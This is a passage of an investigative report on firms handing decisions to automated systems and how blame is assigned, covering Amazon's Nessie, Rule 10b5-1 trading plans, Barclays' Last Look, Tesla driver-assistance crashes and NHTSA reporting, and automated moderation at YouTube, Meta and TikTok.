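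New Jersey and Pennsylvania had less success claiming that Amazon broke their consumer protection laws by keeping Nessie secret. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington permanently dismissed those claims in its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Counts XIV, XV, and XIX* (2025). The judge held that silence is unlawful only where there is a duty to speak, and that Amazon had no duty to tell shoppers about Nessie. The judge knew that Amazon had allegedly paused Nessie during periods of media attention, but this did not change the result. A firm that hides an automated system when public attention is high may therefore break no consumer law by doing so, unless some rule requires disclosure.

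Judge John Chun is due to try the case without a jury on March 29, 2027. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides filed their final pretrial answers on November 25, 2026, with replies due on December 23. The trial date may change because the parties have argued over whether to keep it, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

The FTC and Amazon are also fighting over internal messages that could reveal a motive. The FTC alleges that Amazon executives used Signal's disappearing messages to destroy more than two years of communications, starting in June 2019. Amazon calls this baseless and says it disclosed its use of Signal and collected the conversations from employees' phones. In February 2026 the FTC asked the judge to assume that the deleted chats contained evidence against Amazon, according to the case history in Law360's *Federal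 Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. In July the judge ordered Amazon to hand over several other documents that it had withheld as confidential legal advice.

### Share sales on a schedule

Executives who sell shares under a pre-set plan also give up control to an automatic process, in this case a written schedule that a broker follows. These plans involve no AI, but researchers can look for suspicious timing in them because there are tens of thousands, many with a recorded start date. The US government changed the rules for these plans in 2022, so researchers can also check whether the change reduced suspicious timing.

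US law forbids executives to trade their own company's shares while they are aware of important information that the public does not have. This makes it hard for executives who receive much of their pay in shares to sell them, because they nearly always know something that investors do not. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, introduced Rule 10b5-1 to address this problem. Under the rule, an executive who has no inside information can adopt a written plan that sets the number of shares to sell, the dates and any minimum price. If the executive later learns inside information, the sales can still go ahead, and the plan serves as a legal defence against a charge of insider trading.

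In 2006, the chairman of Datalink set up a plan to sell up to 120,000 shares over one year. The broker could sell up to 30,000 shares a month, only in the first ten business days of each month and never below $3 a share. Because the chairman had fixed these terms in advance, it would be hard to argue that something the chairman learned in the sixth month had prompted that month's sale.

The defence depends on the executive knowing nothing important on the day the plan begins. An executive who already knows that a big customer is leaving can adopt a plan on Monday, sell on Tuesday and cite the plan as evidence of innocence when the share price collapses. The plan made the sale, but the executive timed the handoff with the bad news in mind.

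*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) describes another method, which relies on cancelling the plan. A drug company executive could schedule a sale for shortly before a trial's results come out. If the executive then learns that the drug works, they can cancel the plan and sell later at a higher price. If they learn that it failed, they can let the sale go ahead while the share price is still high. SEC guidance allowed executives to cancel a plan even when they had inside information.

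### Three warning signs

Until recently, outsiders could barely study these plans. Executives had to report a plan's starting date only when they sold certain restricted shares, and they filed 99 per cent of those reports on paper. The SEC kept the paper forms in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days. Larcker and colleagues bought the data from a company that scanned the forms. The data covered 20,595 plans and $105.3 billion of sales by 10,123 executives between January 2016 and May 2020.

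They then compared the performance of each company's shares in the six months after a sale with that of other companies in the same industry. A negative difference means the seller avoided a loss, and three features of a plan predicted this result.

| Warning sign | Share of plans | Later return compared with the industry |
|---|---|---|
| First sale soon after the plan began | 14% within 30 days, 39% within 60 days | -2.5% within 30 days, -1.5% from 30 to 60 days |
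| Only one sale in the plan | 49% | As low as -4% when the sale also came soon |
| First sale before that quarter's earnings announcement | 38% | -2% to -3% |

A plan can have all three features, so the percentages overlap. Sales that came more than 60 days after the plan began did not avoid losses on average, unless the plan contained only one sale. The quickest plans also involved larger sales, with a median of $573,000, compared with $360,000 for plans with a wait of more than six months. In about 1 per cent of plans, selling began on the day the executive adopted the plan.

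An average avoided loss of 2.5 per cent on a sale of $573,000 is worth about $14,000. That average could combine a few executives who escaped a collapse with many who simply needed cash, so some may have avoided much larger losses, even though $14,000 seems a poor reason for a wealthy executive to risk prison. Because the average could hide such differences, Larcker and colleagues say they cannot conclude that any particular trade was improper. Investigators can use the warning signs to decide where to look first, but not to establish what an executive knew.

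### What it took to convict Terren Peizer

Terren Peizer was the executive chairman of Ontrak, a healthcare company that depended heavily on one customer. In June 2024 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him of securities fraud and insider trading. The US Department of Justice called it the first criminal prosecution for insider trading based entirely on an executive's use of Rule 10b5-1 plans.

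According to the department, Peizer adopted a first plan in May 2021, soon after learning that the customer had serious doubts about continuing its contract. In August, Ontrak's chief negotiator told him that the customer would probably end the contract, and he adopted a second plan about an hour later. Two brokers had warned him to wait between adopting a plan and selling, but he refused and both times began selling on the next trading day. Six days after the second plan began, Ontrak announced that it had lost the customer, and its shares fell by more than 44 per cent. Peizer avoided losses of more than $12.5 million, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

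Peizer's plans had the most obvious warning sign, but prosecutors did not have to rely on it. They could show what he knew an hour before he adopted the second plan, and his refusal to wait, despite the brokers' warnings, was good evidence of motive. An Ontrak executive who had heard nothing about the contract could have adopted a plan the same day and sold on the same dates without committing a crime.

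### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 the SEC tightened the rule, mainly by adding a cooling-off period, a required wait between setting up an automated arrangement and its first action. Directors and senior officers must now wait at least 90 days after adopting or changing a plan, and until two business days after the company has published its financial report for the quarter in which they did so. By then, bad news that an executive knew at the start will often be public and reflected in the share price. The SEC had first proposed 120 days, and Larcker and colleagues had recommended four to six months.

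Directors and officers must also certify that they have no inside information when they adopt a plan and that they are acting in good faith. The law already required both, but a signed statement makes it harder for them to claim later that they misunderstood. The SEC banned overlapping plans, because an executive with several could cancel the ones that turned out badly. It limited plans with a single sale to one every 12 months. Companies must now disclose when executives adopt or end plans, and executives must tick a box on their trading reports if a sale came from a plan.

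Business groups and law firms objected to much of this. Some argued that the SEC had exaggerated the abuse, and the American Bar Association warned that a long wait would drive people with legitimate needs for cash to sell outside the plans, where the new conditions do not apply.

### Did executives stop profiting?

Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, studied 174,634 share sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024. Executives obeyed the new waiting period. Among sales under plans with a known starting date, the proportion made within 90 days of that date fell from 31.1 to 1.7 per cent. Most of these quick sales moved to between 90 and 120 days, so many executives waited little longer than they had to.

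The sales also looked less suspicious. Before the reform, share prices tended to rise until an executive sold under a plan and then fall. After the reform, they rose slightly following a sale. Relative to the market, returns in the 30 days after a plan sale were 1.9 percentage points higher than before the reform, and returns over 180 days were 6.3 points higher. Executives were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to sell under a plan shortly before their company reported disappointing earnings.

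An improvement of 6.3 points is surprisingly large. Larcker and colleagues found an average loss of only 2.5 per cent after plans that began selling within 30 days, so even ending such abuse completely should have had a smaller effect. Something else probably contributed, and Kim and colleagues note that the market was falling in 2022, during the earlier part of their study, and rising in the later part. They therefore also compared plan sales with executives' ordinary sales in the same period, and plan sales still improved more. This comparison is better evidence for the reform than the 6.3 points.

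Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, reached a gloomier conclusion from 158,000 sales by executives. They too found that, before the reform, executives did unusually well from single-sale plans and from sales soon after a plan began. The reform closed these loopholes, but executives' returns relative to the market did not get worse. The researchers suggest that many executives had already been policing themselves and that others moved their opportunistic trades to just within the new rule's limits.

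Both results can be right if abusive trades were a small part of the total. In the data from Kim and colleagues, plan sales made up about half of all sales, and about 31 per cent of them came within 90 days, so these quick plan sales were roughly one in six of all sales. If each avoided a 3 per cent loss, a reform that completely ended that advantage would change the average for all sales by only about half a percentage point, and the average for plan sales by less than one. Changes that small are hard to detect among ordinary share price movements.

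The overall effect would be even smaller because some companies already made their executives wait, so the new rule changed little for them. Kim and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from companies where quick sales had been common.

Executives may also have found other ways to profit. An executive who knows about a problem that will take five months to become public can still adopt a plan and sell on day 91. Kim and colleagues looked separately at "potential abusers", people who before the reform had sold within 90 days of starting a plan. After the reform, these people used plans less, and their sales outside plans still looked opportunistic. But they made about as many outside sales as before, so they do not seem to have simply moved all their old trades there. The label is also broad, covering people responsible for 69 per cent of the sales in the analysis.

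The reform therefore ended most quick sales and probably reduced the profit from plans at the companies with the loosest controls. It is unclear whether the reform reduced executives' overall gains from inside knowledge. It may also have done some harm, because Kim and colleagues found that share prices became slightly less efficient at the companies it affected most.

Executives can still cancel a plan, and companies need only report this in their next quarterly or annual filing. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after cancellations, as one would expect if executives stopped selling because they knew good news was coming. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that opposed the reform, had offered the SEC a more innocent explanation, which was that some executives cancel sales about to happen at a very favourable moment to avoid looking as though they profited from inside knowledge.

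The reform seems to have worked better against a simpler practice, the backdating of share gifts. Executives who give shares to charity can get a larger tax benefit if the gift falls on a day when the price is high. They used to be able to report gifts long afterwards, so they could pick a past peak and claim to have made the gift then. The SEC now requires a report within two business days, which makes it much harder to invent a convenient date. Before the change, prices tended to fall after the stated date of a gift, and Kim and colleagues found that this pattern has since disappeared.

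### Barclays and the rejected trades

Barclays used an automated system that selected the profitable option for the bank on every order, so it did not need to choose when to put the system in control. The bank let clients trade currencies electronically at prices it quoted on a screen. When a client accepted a price, the system, called Last Look, held the order for a fraction of a second while the bank checked whether the market had moved. The system could reject the trade if it had become unprofitable for Barclays.

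A bank can use such a delay honestly, to protect itself from very fast traders who accept an out-of-date price just after the market has moved. But New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, found that Barclays had used Last Look much more broadly, to reject orders simply because they would lose the bank money. Barclays settled the case without a trial by accepting a consent order in November 2015. It paid a $150 million penalty and agreed to dismiss a senior employee.

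The misconduct also included misleading clients. When clients asked why their trades had failed, staff blamed technical problems or gave vague answers instead of explaining that the system had rejected the trades as unprofitable. In a 2011 email, a senior manager told staff to avoid mentioning Last Look and, if anyone asked, to "obfuscate and stonewall".

Staff were telling the truth if they said a computer had rejected the order. The deception was in making a deliberate commercial rule sound like a fault. Labelling each order as handled by a person or a machine would not have exposed this, because nobody disputed that the machine was in control. Clients would have needed to know the rule it was following. The regulator could prove the misleading explanations were deliberate because a manager had put the instruction in writing.

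## What happens when drivers say the car was in control?

After a car crash or a traffic stop, the main dispute is often whether a machine was in control. At Barclays, nobody disputed that a machine had rejected the trades. In 2026, drivers in several US states told police that the car had been driving itself, and some of them were probably telling the truth. Police arrested them anyway, because the systems they were using require human supervision at all times. The claim can still matter in a lawsuit against the car's maker, and checking it requires finding out who or what controlled the car in the last few seconds before the crash.

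### Who is responsible at each level of automation

Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 1 to 5. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, defines them in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes.

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
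| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drive, with full attention |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed in some circumstances | Stay fully engaged in the driving throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Take over whenever the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits | Nothing while the car is within those limits |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

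A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are both Level 2. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving after regulators and car experts complained that it was misleading. At Level 3 and above, the system does all the driving while it is on, and some countries have laws that shift liability when the car takes over.

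At Level 2, drivers remain responsible when they hand the driving to the car. Police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and Electrek reports that its driver told them "I wasn't driving. I had auto assist on". The police department replied that the driver is legally responsible whichever system is on. The excuse may even make things worse for the driver, because it comes close to admitting that nobody was supervising the car.

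The last few seconds matter because control can change hands while a crash is developing. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres every second. A record that shows only who had control at the moment of impact can mislead by listing a human who had just received control, like the remote supervisor of the warehouse vehicle, or by listing the machine when the driver had floored the accelerator with the system still on.

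### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver, who was alone in the car, had minor injuries. He told police the car had been in Full Self-Driving mode and told paramedics it was on "Autopilot", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). He said he was making a food delivery, changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out".

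The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, published its first findings on July 15. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It also cites data from the car showing that he overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where the car had to turn, and security footage shows it going straight on.

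Prosecutors had already charged the driver with manslaughter, and ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports details from the court documents. Investigators said that within six seconds the accelerator was fully pressed and the car had reached 73 mph. They found no mechanical fault and said the driver did not brake or try to turn away. He had earlier used Full Self-Driving for several deliveries without trouble. Investigators also found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid" and "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough 2026".

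Those searches suggest that he wanted the car to go faster and might well have pressed the accelerator, but they don't show what he was doing at the time of the crash. He could have floored the pedal on purpose and then invented the blackout. He could also have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or have lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, in which case his account is true. Tests found no alcohol or common street drugs, and no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. That makes a medical cause less likely, but he could still have fainted or fallen asleep. Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, so the case could depend on which of these happened.

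His motive for telling police about the self-driving mode is also unproven. He may have been trying to shift the blame or simply describing the last thing he remembered. The NTSB calls its findings preliminary and has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Why "on" and "off" are both wrong

The NTSB found that the software was engaged in the Katy case, as the driver had told police, and that he was overriding it with his foot. His account is misleading only if it implies that the software chose the speed. Press coverage nonetheless treated the findings as contradicting him. Condon wrote that the driver had told police the software was on, "but" that the NTSB found he had overridden it.

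Logging this crash as "self-driving on" would suggest the software accelerated to more than 70 mph on a residential street. Logging it as "off" would hide the possibility that the driver was still relying on the car to steer, or to stop at the end of the road. The headline on Condon's article says a human was steering, but the NTSB's findings mention only the accelerator. According to the court documents, the steering wheel turned right when the car was due to turn left, but this doesn't show whether the driver or the software turned it. An accurate record would show separately who or what was controlling the steering, the accelerator and the brakes.

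Tesla has an obvious interest in how people describe the crash. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that cars in Full Self-Driving mode drive slowly through neighbourhoods. Another executive said the driver had floored the accelerator, which the NTSB's data support. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* concludes that this finding "clears" the software in this crash, which goes further than the NTSB did. It is still unclear whether the car warned the driver, and whether a driver-assistance system should stay engaged while someone drives at more than twice the speed limit. The dead woman's daughter and son-in-law are suing both Tesla and the driver, and say Tesla was at least partly responsible, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Family of woman killed when Tesla crashed into Texas home suing company* (2026).

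### Drunk drivers who relied on the car

Some drivers seem to hand over control because they are unfit to drive. At about 2 a.m. on April 24, 2026, Florida troopers found a Tesla stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 75 near Sarasota, with a 37-year-old woman unresponsive at the wheel. IBTimes UK's *Drunk Woman Driving Home Via Tesla Autopilot Apprehended, Charged With DUI* reports that Autopilot stopped the car after she did not respond to a series of warnings. Hoodline's *Troopers Bust Sarasota Woman Snoozing In Tesla On I-75 For DUI* (2026) reports that her alcohol level was nearly twice the legal limit.

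There is good evidence that the system was in control in this case, because the car did what it is designed to do when a driver stops responding. The case also shows the limits of Level 2. The system needed a human to take over, and when none did, it stopped the car in a live lane at night, where another car could have hit it.

In Indiana that November, a Tesla ran into two lit arrow boards that were directing traffic around roadworks on Interstate 70. Troopers found that the car was in self-driving mode and measured the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 per cent, according to Construction Equipment's *Drunk Driver Puts Tesla in Self-Driving Mode, Hits Arrow Boards* (2026). The limit in Indiana is 0.08. Nothing in the police account suggests that the driver offered the self-driving system as an excuse. The account also doesn't show that she turned it on because she had been drinking, since she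 may use it on every motorway trip.

If these drivers did choose driver assistance because they were drunk, they chose when to hand over control, but apparently to get home rather than to escape blame. A drunk driver could also use the system to hide the offence, since a car that stays in its lane attracts less police attention than one that weaves. Nothing reported about either case points to that motive, and it would be very hard to prove without a confession or a message to a friend.

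### Drivers who blamed the car afterwards

Other drivers mentioned the system only after police had stopped them. On August 16, 2026, an Arizona trooper caught a Tesla travelling at 78 mph on the shoulder of Interstate 10, through a 55 mph construction zone full of workers. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Tesla driver blames 'self-driving' tech for 80-mph work-zone DUI* (2026) reports that the driver showed signs of impairment, admitted to a "couple" of beers and said the car was in "self-driving" mode. He failed several sobriety tests and refused a preliminary breath test. State officials responded that drivers must be alert and ready to intervene, whatever the system is called.

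A month later, police in Leesburg, Florida, arrested a man who said he had not been driving because his Tesla Cybertruck can drive itself (WFTV, *Leesburg man arrested for DUI after claiming Tesla Cybertruck was driving itself*, 2026). Someone had called the police after seeing the truck stopped in the middle of the road and a man in the driver's seat who seemed to be slurring his words (STAR 94.5, *WTH?*, 2026).

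Drivers have used this excuse since at least January 2018, when the California Highway Patrol found a man passed out in a Tesla on San Francisco's Bay Bridge with more than twice the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. He said he had set the car on autopilot. In a tweet about towing the car away, the patrol wrote, "no it didn't drive itself to the tow yard" (Fortune, 2018).

These claims that the car was in control may be true, although the police treated them as excuses. The Arizona driver could have turned the system on in Tucson because he had been drinking, in which case he both relied on the car and blamed it. We can't tell from the timing of his statement, because a driver who really had handed over control would also mention it only when the police arrived. The car's data could show whether the system was on, but not why.

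In a drink-driving case, the police rarely need to establish whether the driver or the car was in control. Florida's law covers anyone in "actual physical control" of a vehicle. *Florida's Self-Driving Cars Raise New Questions About Drunk Driving Laws* (Florida Media Now, 2025) explains that this can include a drunk person behind the wheel of a parked car who has the means to operate it. Courts have upheld convictions of people found asleep with the keys in the ignition. A driver who could have taken over from Autopilot at any moment has a weaker defence than someone asleep in a parked car. It is harder to say whether a drunk person in a fully self-driving car has physical control of it, but at Level 4 the answer should arguably be no.

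All of these stories come from arrests that made the news, so they are a poor guide to how often the excuse works. If a driver had persuaded an officer to let them go because the car was driving, the police would not have issued a press release about it.

### When control returns just before a crash

Sober drivers can also stop supervising. In October 2026 a Tesla drove past flares and cones at the scene of a fatal crash in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that the driver, who was sober, told officers he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. If he meant this as an excuse, it was a bad one, because he was admitting that he had not been supervising the car.

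NHTSA had begun investigating Autopilot in 2021 because of crashes like this one, in which Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (June 2022) analyses 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. On average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact". At 70 mph, that leaves the driver less than 31 metres, which is too short for almost anyone to notice a hazard, brake and stop.

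Critics saw a motive for Tesla, which can truthfully say that Autopilot was off when a crash happened if it switches off just before. Futurism argued that the finding casts doubt on the crash reports Musk often circulates that appear to exonerate Autopilot. This would be the pattern in which control returns to a human just before harm occurs, here under a rule the manufacturer wrote in advance.

NHTSA gave no reason why Autopilot switched off when it did, and did not say whether Tesla had designed it to avoid blame. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the crashes, and the handover may be a side effect of that. A driver who looks up late and wrenches the wheel also switches off Autopilot's steering. Either would produce the same timing without any intent to avoid blame, so the average of less than one second between handover and impact cannot show whether Tesla intended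 it. Only Tesla's design documents or internal messages could show that.

NHTSA was worried about the period before the switch. Where video was available, an attentive driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars detected hands on the wheel in every case. Nine of the 11 drivers had received no attention alert until the final minute, and four of those received none at all during that last use of Autopilot. These drivers were passing the car's attention check without paying attention. NHTSA pointed out that driver misuse does not rule out a system defect, especially when the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

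Before closing its investigation in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) concludes that Tesla was an "industry outlier" that combined a very permissive Autopilot with a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla had recalled every model with Autopilot, conceding that in certain circumstances its controls might not be enough for a system that needs constant supervision. NHTSA found a safety defect but did not rule on whether Tesla meant to shift blame.

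A company can benefit from that defect without having planned it. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) describes how a system that works almost perfectly makes its driver complacent, and argues that Tesla's data logging then often places legal responsibility on the driver. Such a driver is in much the same position as the pilots of Flight 447.

### Switches that drivers do not notice

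Drivers can also regain control without realizing it. Autopilot has one function that steers and another that controls speed. In the part of its review with the most detailed data, NHTSA found 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the speed control stayed on. A firm nudge of the wheel could do this. The car then drifted out of its lane, and in 43 cases it crashed less than five seconds after the nudge.

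Such a driver might later honestly tell police that the car was steering, even though the data would show that it was not. NHTSA partly blamed Autopilot's design. Autopilot's steering resisted the driver's adjustments and then switched off, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves.

The same review provides the closest available estimate of how often such claims are mistaken. NHTSA set aside 81 of the 956 crashes, about 8 per cent, because they were unrelated to Autopilot or because Autopilot was not fully engaged. The figure is rough because many of the allegations reached NHTSA in manufacturers' reports and did not necessarily start with a driver, and because the agency could not classify another 131 crashes. Still, it suggests that most claims that Autopilot was involved have some basis.

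### The 30-second reporting rule

Under NHTSA's reporting order, a company must report a serious crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. This is an attribution window, a fixed time around a handoff during which a rule treats the earlier controller as still involved. It covers a system that switches off one second before impact, as well as one that a driver disengages with an accidental nudge during that time. The definition of "engaged" also includes attempts to turn the system on that the car rejected or someone aborted.

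The current version took effect on June 16, 2025. For driver assistance, it covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies must report such a crash within five days of learning of it. The previous version allowed one day, and Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the change as a significant easing. Companies that operate automated driving systems (Level 3 and above) must also report crashes in which a vehicle has to be towed, and send monthly reports of many minor ones. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

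NHTSA's crash reporting order runs for three years from when the agency issued it in 2025, and NHTSA still described the reporting duties as current in May 2026, when it sought to renew its approval to collect the reports. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* gave an earlier expiry date, April 2026, and said that NHTSA planned to make the order permanent.

The rule has a gap, because a company can report only the crashes it hears about. A news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. But NHTSA found in 2024 that, for the most part, Tesla's cars automatically send crash data only when an airbag or similar device goes off, which happens in about 18 per cent of crashes reported to police. If a driver hurts someone in a milder crash and never mentions Autopilot, Tesla may not know there is anything to report.

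The order also doesn't address fault. The Katy crash meets its reporting conditions because the system was engaged and someone died, so it belongs in the same data as a crash in which Autopilot steered into a fire engine and disengaged at the last moment. Counting every report as a software failure would therefore blame the software for the car's speed in the Katy crash, when the driver was pressing the accelerator.

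## Do platforms use automated moderation to avoid blame?

Social media platforms can shift decisions from people to software by lowering the confidence score at which the software removes a post without human review. Outsiders rarely see such a change, so a platform could easily time one to avoid blame. No public evidence proves that a platform has done so. A few episodes partly fit this pattern, but each also has an ordinary explanation.

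### How a post gets removed

A platform typically runs new posts through a classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a particular rule. The software automatically removes posts that score above a set level, called the confidence threshold. Posts with middling scores go to human reviewers, and the rest stay up unless somebody reports them. Users can appeal the removal of their posts, and either a person or another program decides the appeal.

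Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts a day. The software removes the 100 that score above 95 per cent and sends the other 900 to reviewers. An engineer then lowers the threshold to 80 per cent, so the software removes another 300 posts a day and reviewers see only 600. If the reviewers would have kept half of those 300 posts up, the change takes down 150 acceptable posts a day.

The engineer has handed control of those 300 posts to the software. But the software was running before and after the change, so a control record that showed only whether it was on would not show the handoff. The platform could lower the threshold for an election and raise it afterwards, while truthfully saying throughout that it uses both people and software.

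### When YouTube lost its reviewers

In spring 2020, the pandemic led YouTube to hand more moderation decisions to software, and the company announced the change publicly. The software normally flags videos for human reviewers, who approve millions of them every quarter. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options the company had with its reviewers at home. It could remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or it could let the software remove more videos unchecked, knowing that some of them broke no rule. YouTube chose the second, and deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

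YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 5.6 million in the previous three months, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, as MyJoyOnline reported, and the share that succeeded rose from 25 to 50 per cent. YouTube therefore reinstated roughly 163,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter.

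Appeals stayed at about 3 per cent of removals, but more of them succeeded, which is what one would expect if the software was removing more videos that were acceptable. Reinstated videos were only 1.4 per cent of all removals, but that is not the overall error rate, because nobody knows how many of the creators who did not appeal would have won.

YouTube also limited the harm to creators. It normally gives them "strikes" for breaking its rules, but it stopped doing so for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident in the decision. It also set aside extra staff for appeals.

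The pandemic, not YouTube, determined when the handoff happened, and YouTube had warned creators in March that removals might rise. YouTube did choose to risk removing too much rather than too little. That may have suited it, since a violent video left up can cause more public anger than a harmless one taken down. But it disclosed the choice and published the resulting rise in removals and successful appeals. A platform that secretly lowered its removal thresholds to avoid blame would show much the same rise, so the figures alone would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

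### Meta's lower thresholds during the Gaza war

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a similar change after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. Much of what is known about it comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overturn them. Meta told the Board that violent and graphic posts had surged, and that it had temporarily lowered the confidence thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. The change covered Meta's policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment.

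The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns an Instagram video from November 2023 that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed the video under the graphic violence policy and rejected the user's appeal, without human review at either stage. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen only after the Board had selected the case. The company then accepted that it should not have removed the video, because its policy allows such images when people share them to raise awareness.

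The Board found that insufficient human oversight of automated moderation in a crisis can lead to the wrongful removal of speech of great public interest. It said only that the lower thresholds "may" have made the problem worse, and it was right to be cautious. Meta said it had rejected the appeal automatically because the classifier had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. If so, the software might have removed the video under the old threshold too. The case proves that the software handled both the removal and the appeal alone, but not that the threshold change caused the removal.

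Nothing in the Board's findings suggests that Meta wanted to shift blame to its software. Meta did hand more control to automated moderation when public attention was at its highest, which is consistent with trying to avoid scrutiny. But the war that drew the attention also produced a flood of violent videos, and a platform with too few reviewers to handle them would lower its thresholds for automated removal even if nobody were watching. Meta had still not restored the old thresholds by December 11, more than two months later. That delay would be suspicious if the war had ended, but it was still going on.

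Meta also had the software remove copies of videos that its staff had already judged to break the rules. It withheld the usual strikes for these removals, because a user who posted several copies could otherwise have lost their account. These removals are hard to label as human or automated, because a person judged the original video but nobody looked at what later users wrote about it. A caption condemning the violence can make the same footage acceptable.

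The Oversight Board had asked Meta to tell users when software had removed their posts, and to publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers later reversed. By December 2023, the Board was still waiting for evidence that Meta was telling users, and it urged further progress on publishing the figures. The reversal figures would help outsiders notice if Meta lowered the threshold for automated removal, because reversals should rise when the software starts removing doubtful posts.

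### When a platform calls a removal an error

A platform under criticism can say that a removal was a technical error. Barclays staff gave clients similar excuses for rejected trades, although the system had worked as the bank intended. In moderation, "error" can mean either that the software broke down or that it worked properly and removed an acceptable post because somebody had set the threshold low. In the second case, the platform chose to accept more mistakes, and calling one of them a technical error hides that choice.

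A user whose post is removed cannot easily tell which of these happened. They would need to know the post's score, the threshold that day and whether anyone had recently changed it. The user who posted the Al-Shifa video learned the reason for the removal because the Board took the case and Meta answered its questions. The Board selects only a small number of cases to review, so most users could not check an explanation for a removal.

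### TikTok's cuts in Berlin and London

TikTok moved work away from its own moderators more openly in 2025, by cutting their jobs. In Berlin, where it had about 400 employees, it planned to cut 150 jobs in trust and safety, the department that handles moderation, and 15 in another team. TikTok intended to replace the workers with AI or outside contractors and gave efficiency as the reason (Eurofound, 2025). The trade union ver.di organised strikes in July and September and accused management of blocking negotiations over severance pay.

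The London dispute is mainly about timing. On August 22, 2025, TikTok told its London moderators that they were at risk of redundancy, seven days before they were due to vote on forming a union. It then suspended the ballot, citing "exceptional circumstances". John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) told The Independent that "the timing is deliberate".

About 400 TikTok moderators lost their jobs before Christmas, and three of them have brought an employment tribunal claim, according to TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* (2026). TikTok calls the claim "baseless" and says the cuts were part of a global reorganisation made possible by better technology.

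The workers' supporters cite TikTok's earlier plans as well as the date. Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, a press release from a group backing the claim, points to TikTok's June 2025 promise of more than 500 new UK jobs and to internal documents from May that planned for human moderation to continue in London until at least the end of the year.

Both are weaker than they first appear. Foxglove's head of legal said that TikTok had promised to hire hundreds more moderators, but in the passage Foxglove quotes, TikTok promised only more UK jobs, without saying which kind. The May plan was also close to what happened, because most of the year had passed by the time the moderators left. The plan does suggest that TikTok sped up or changed its plans over the summer, and the tribunal may want to know why.

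Some evidence also supports TikTok's explanation. The company was already cutting UK moderation jobs in October 2024, when it told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2024) that automated technologies removed 80 per cent of content that broke its rules. The cuts in Berlin, and others in the Netherlands, came before those in London. The London announcement may have fallen close to the vote by coincidence, as part of a worldwide programme of cuts. But even if the programme was real, TikTok could have brought the announcement forward to stop the vote. Messages between managers about the date would be much better evidence than the date itself.

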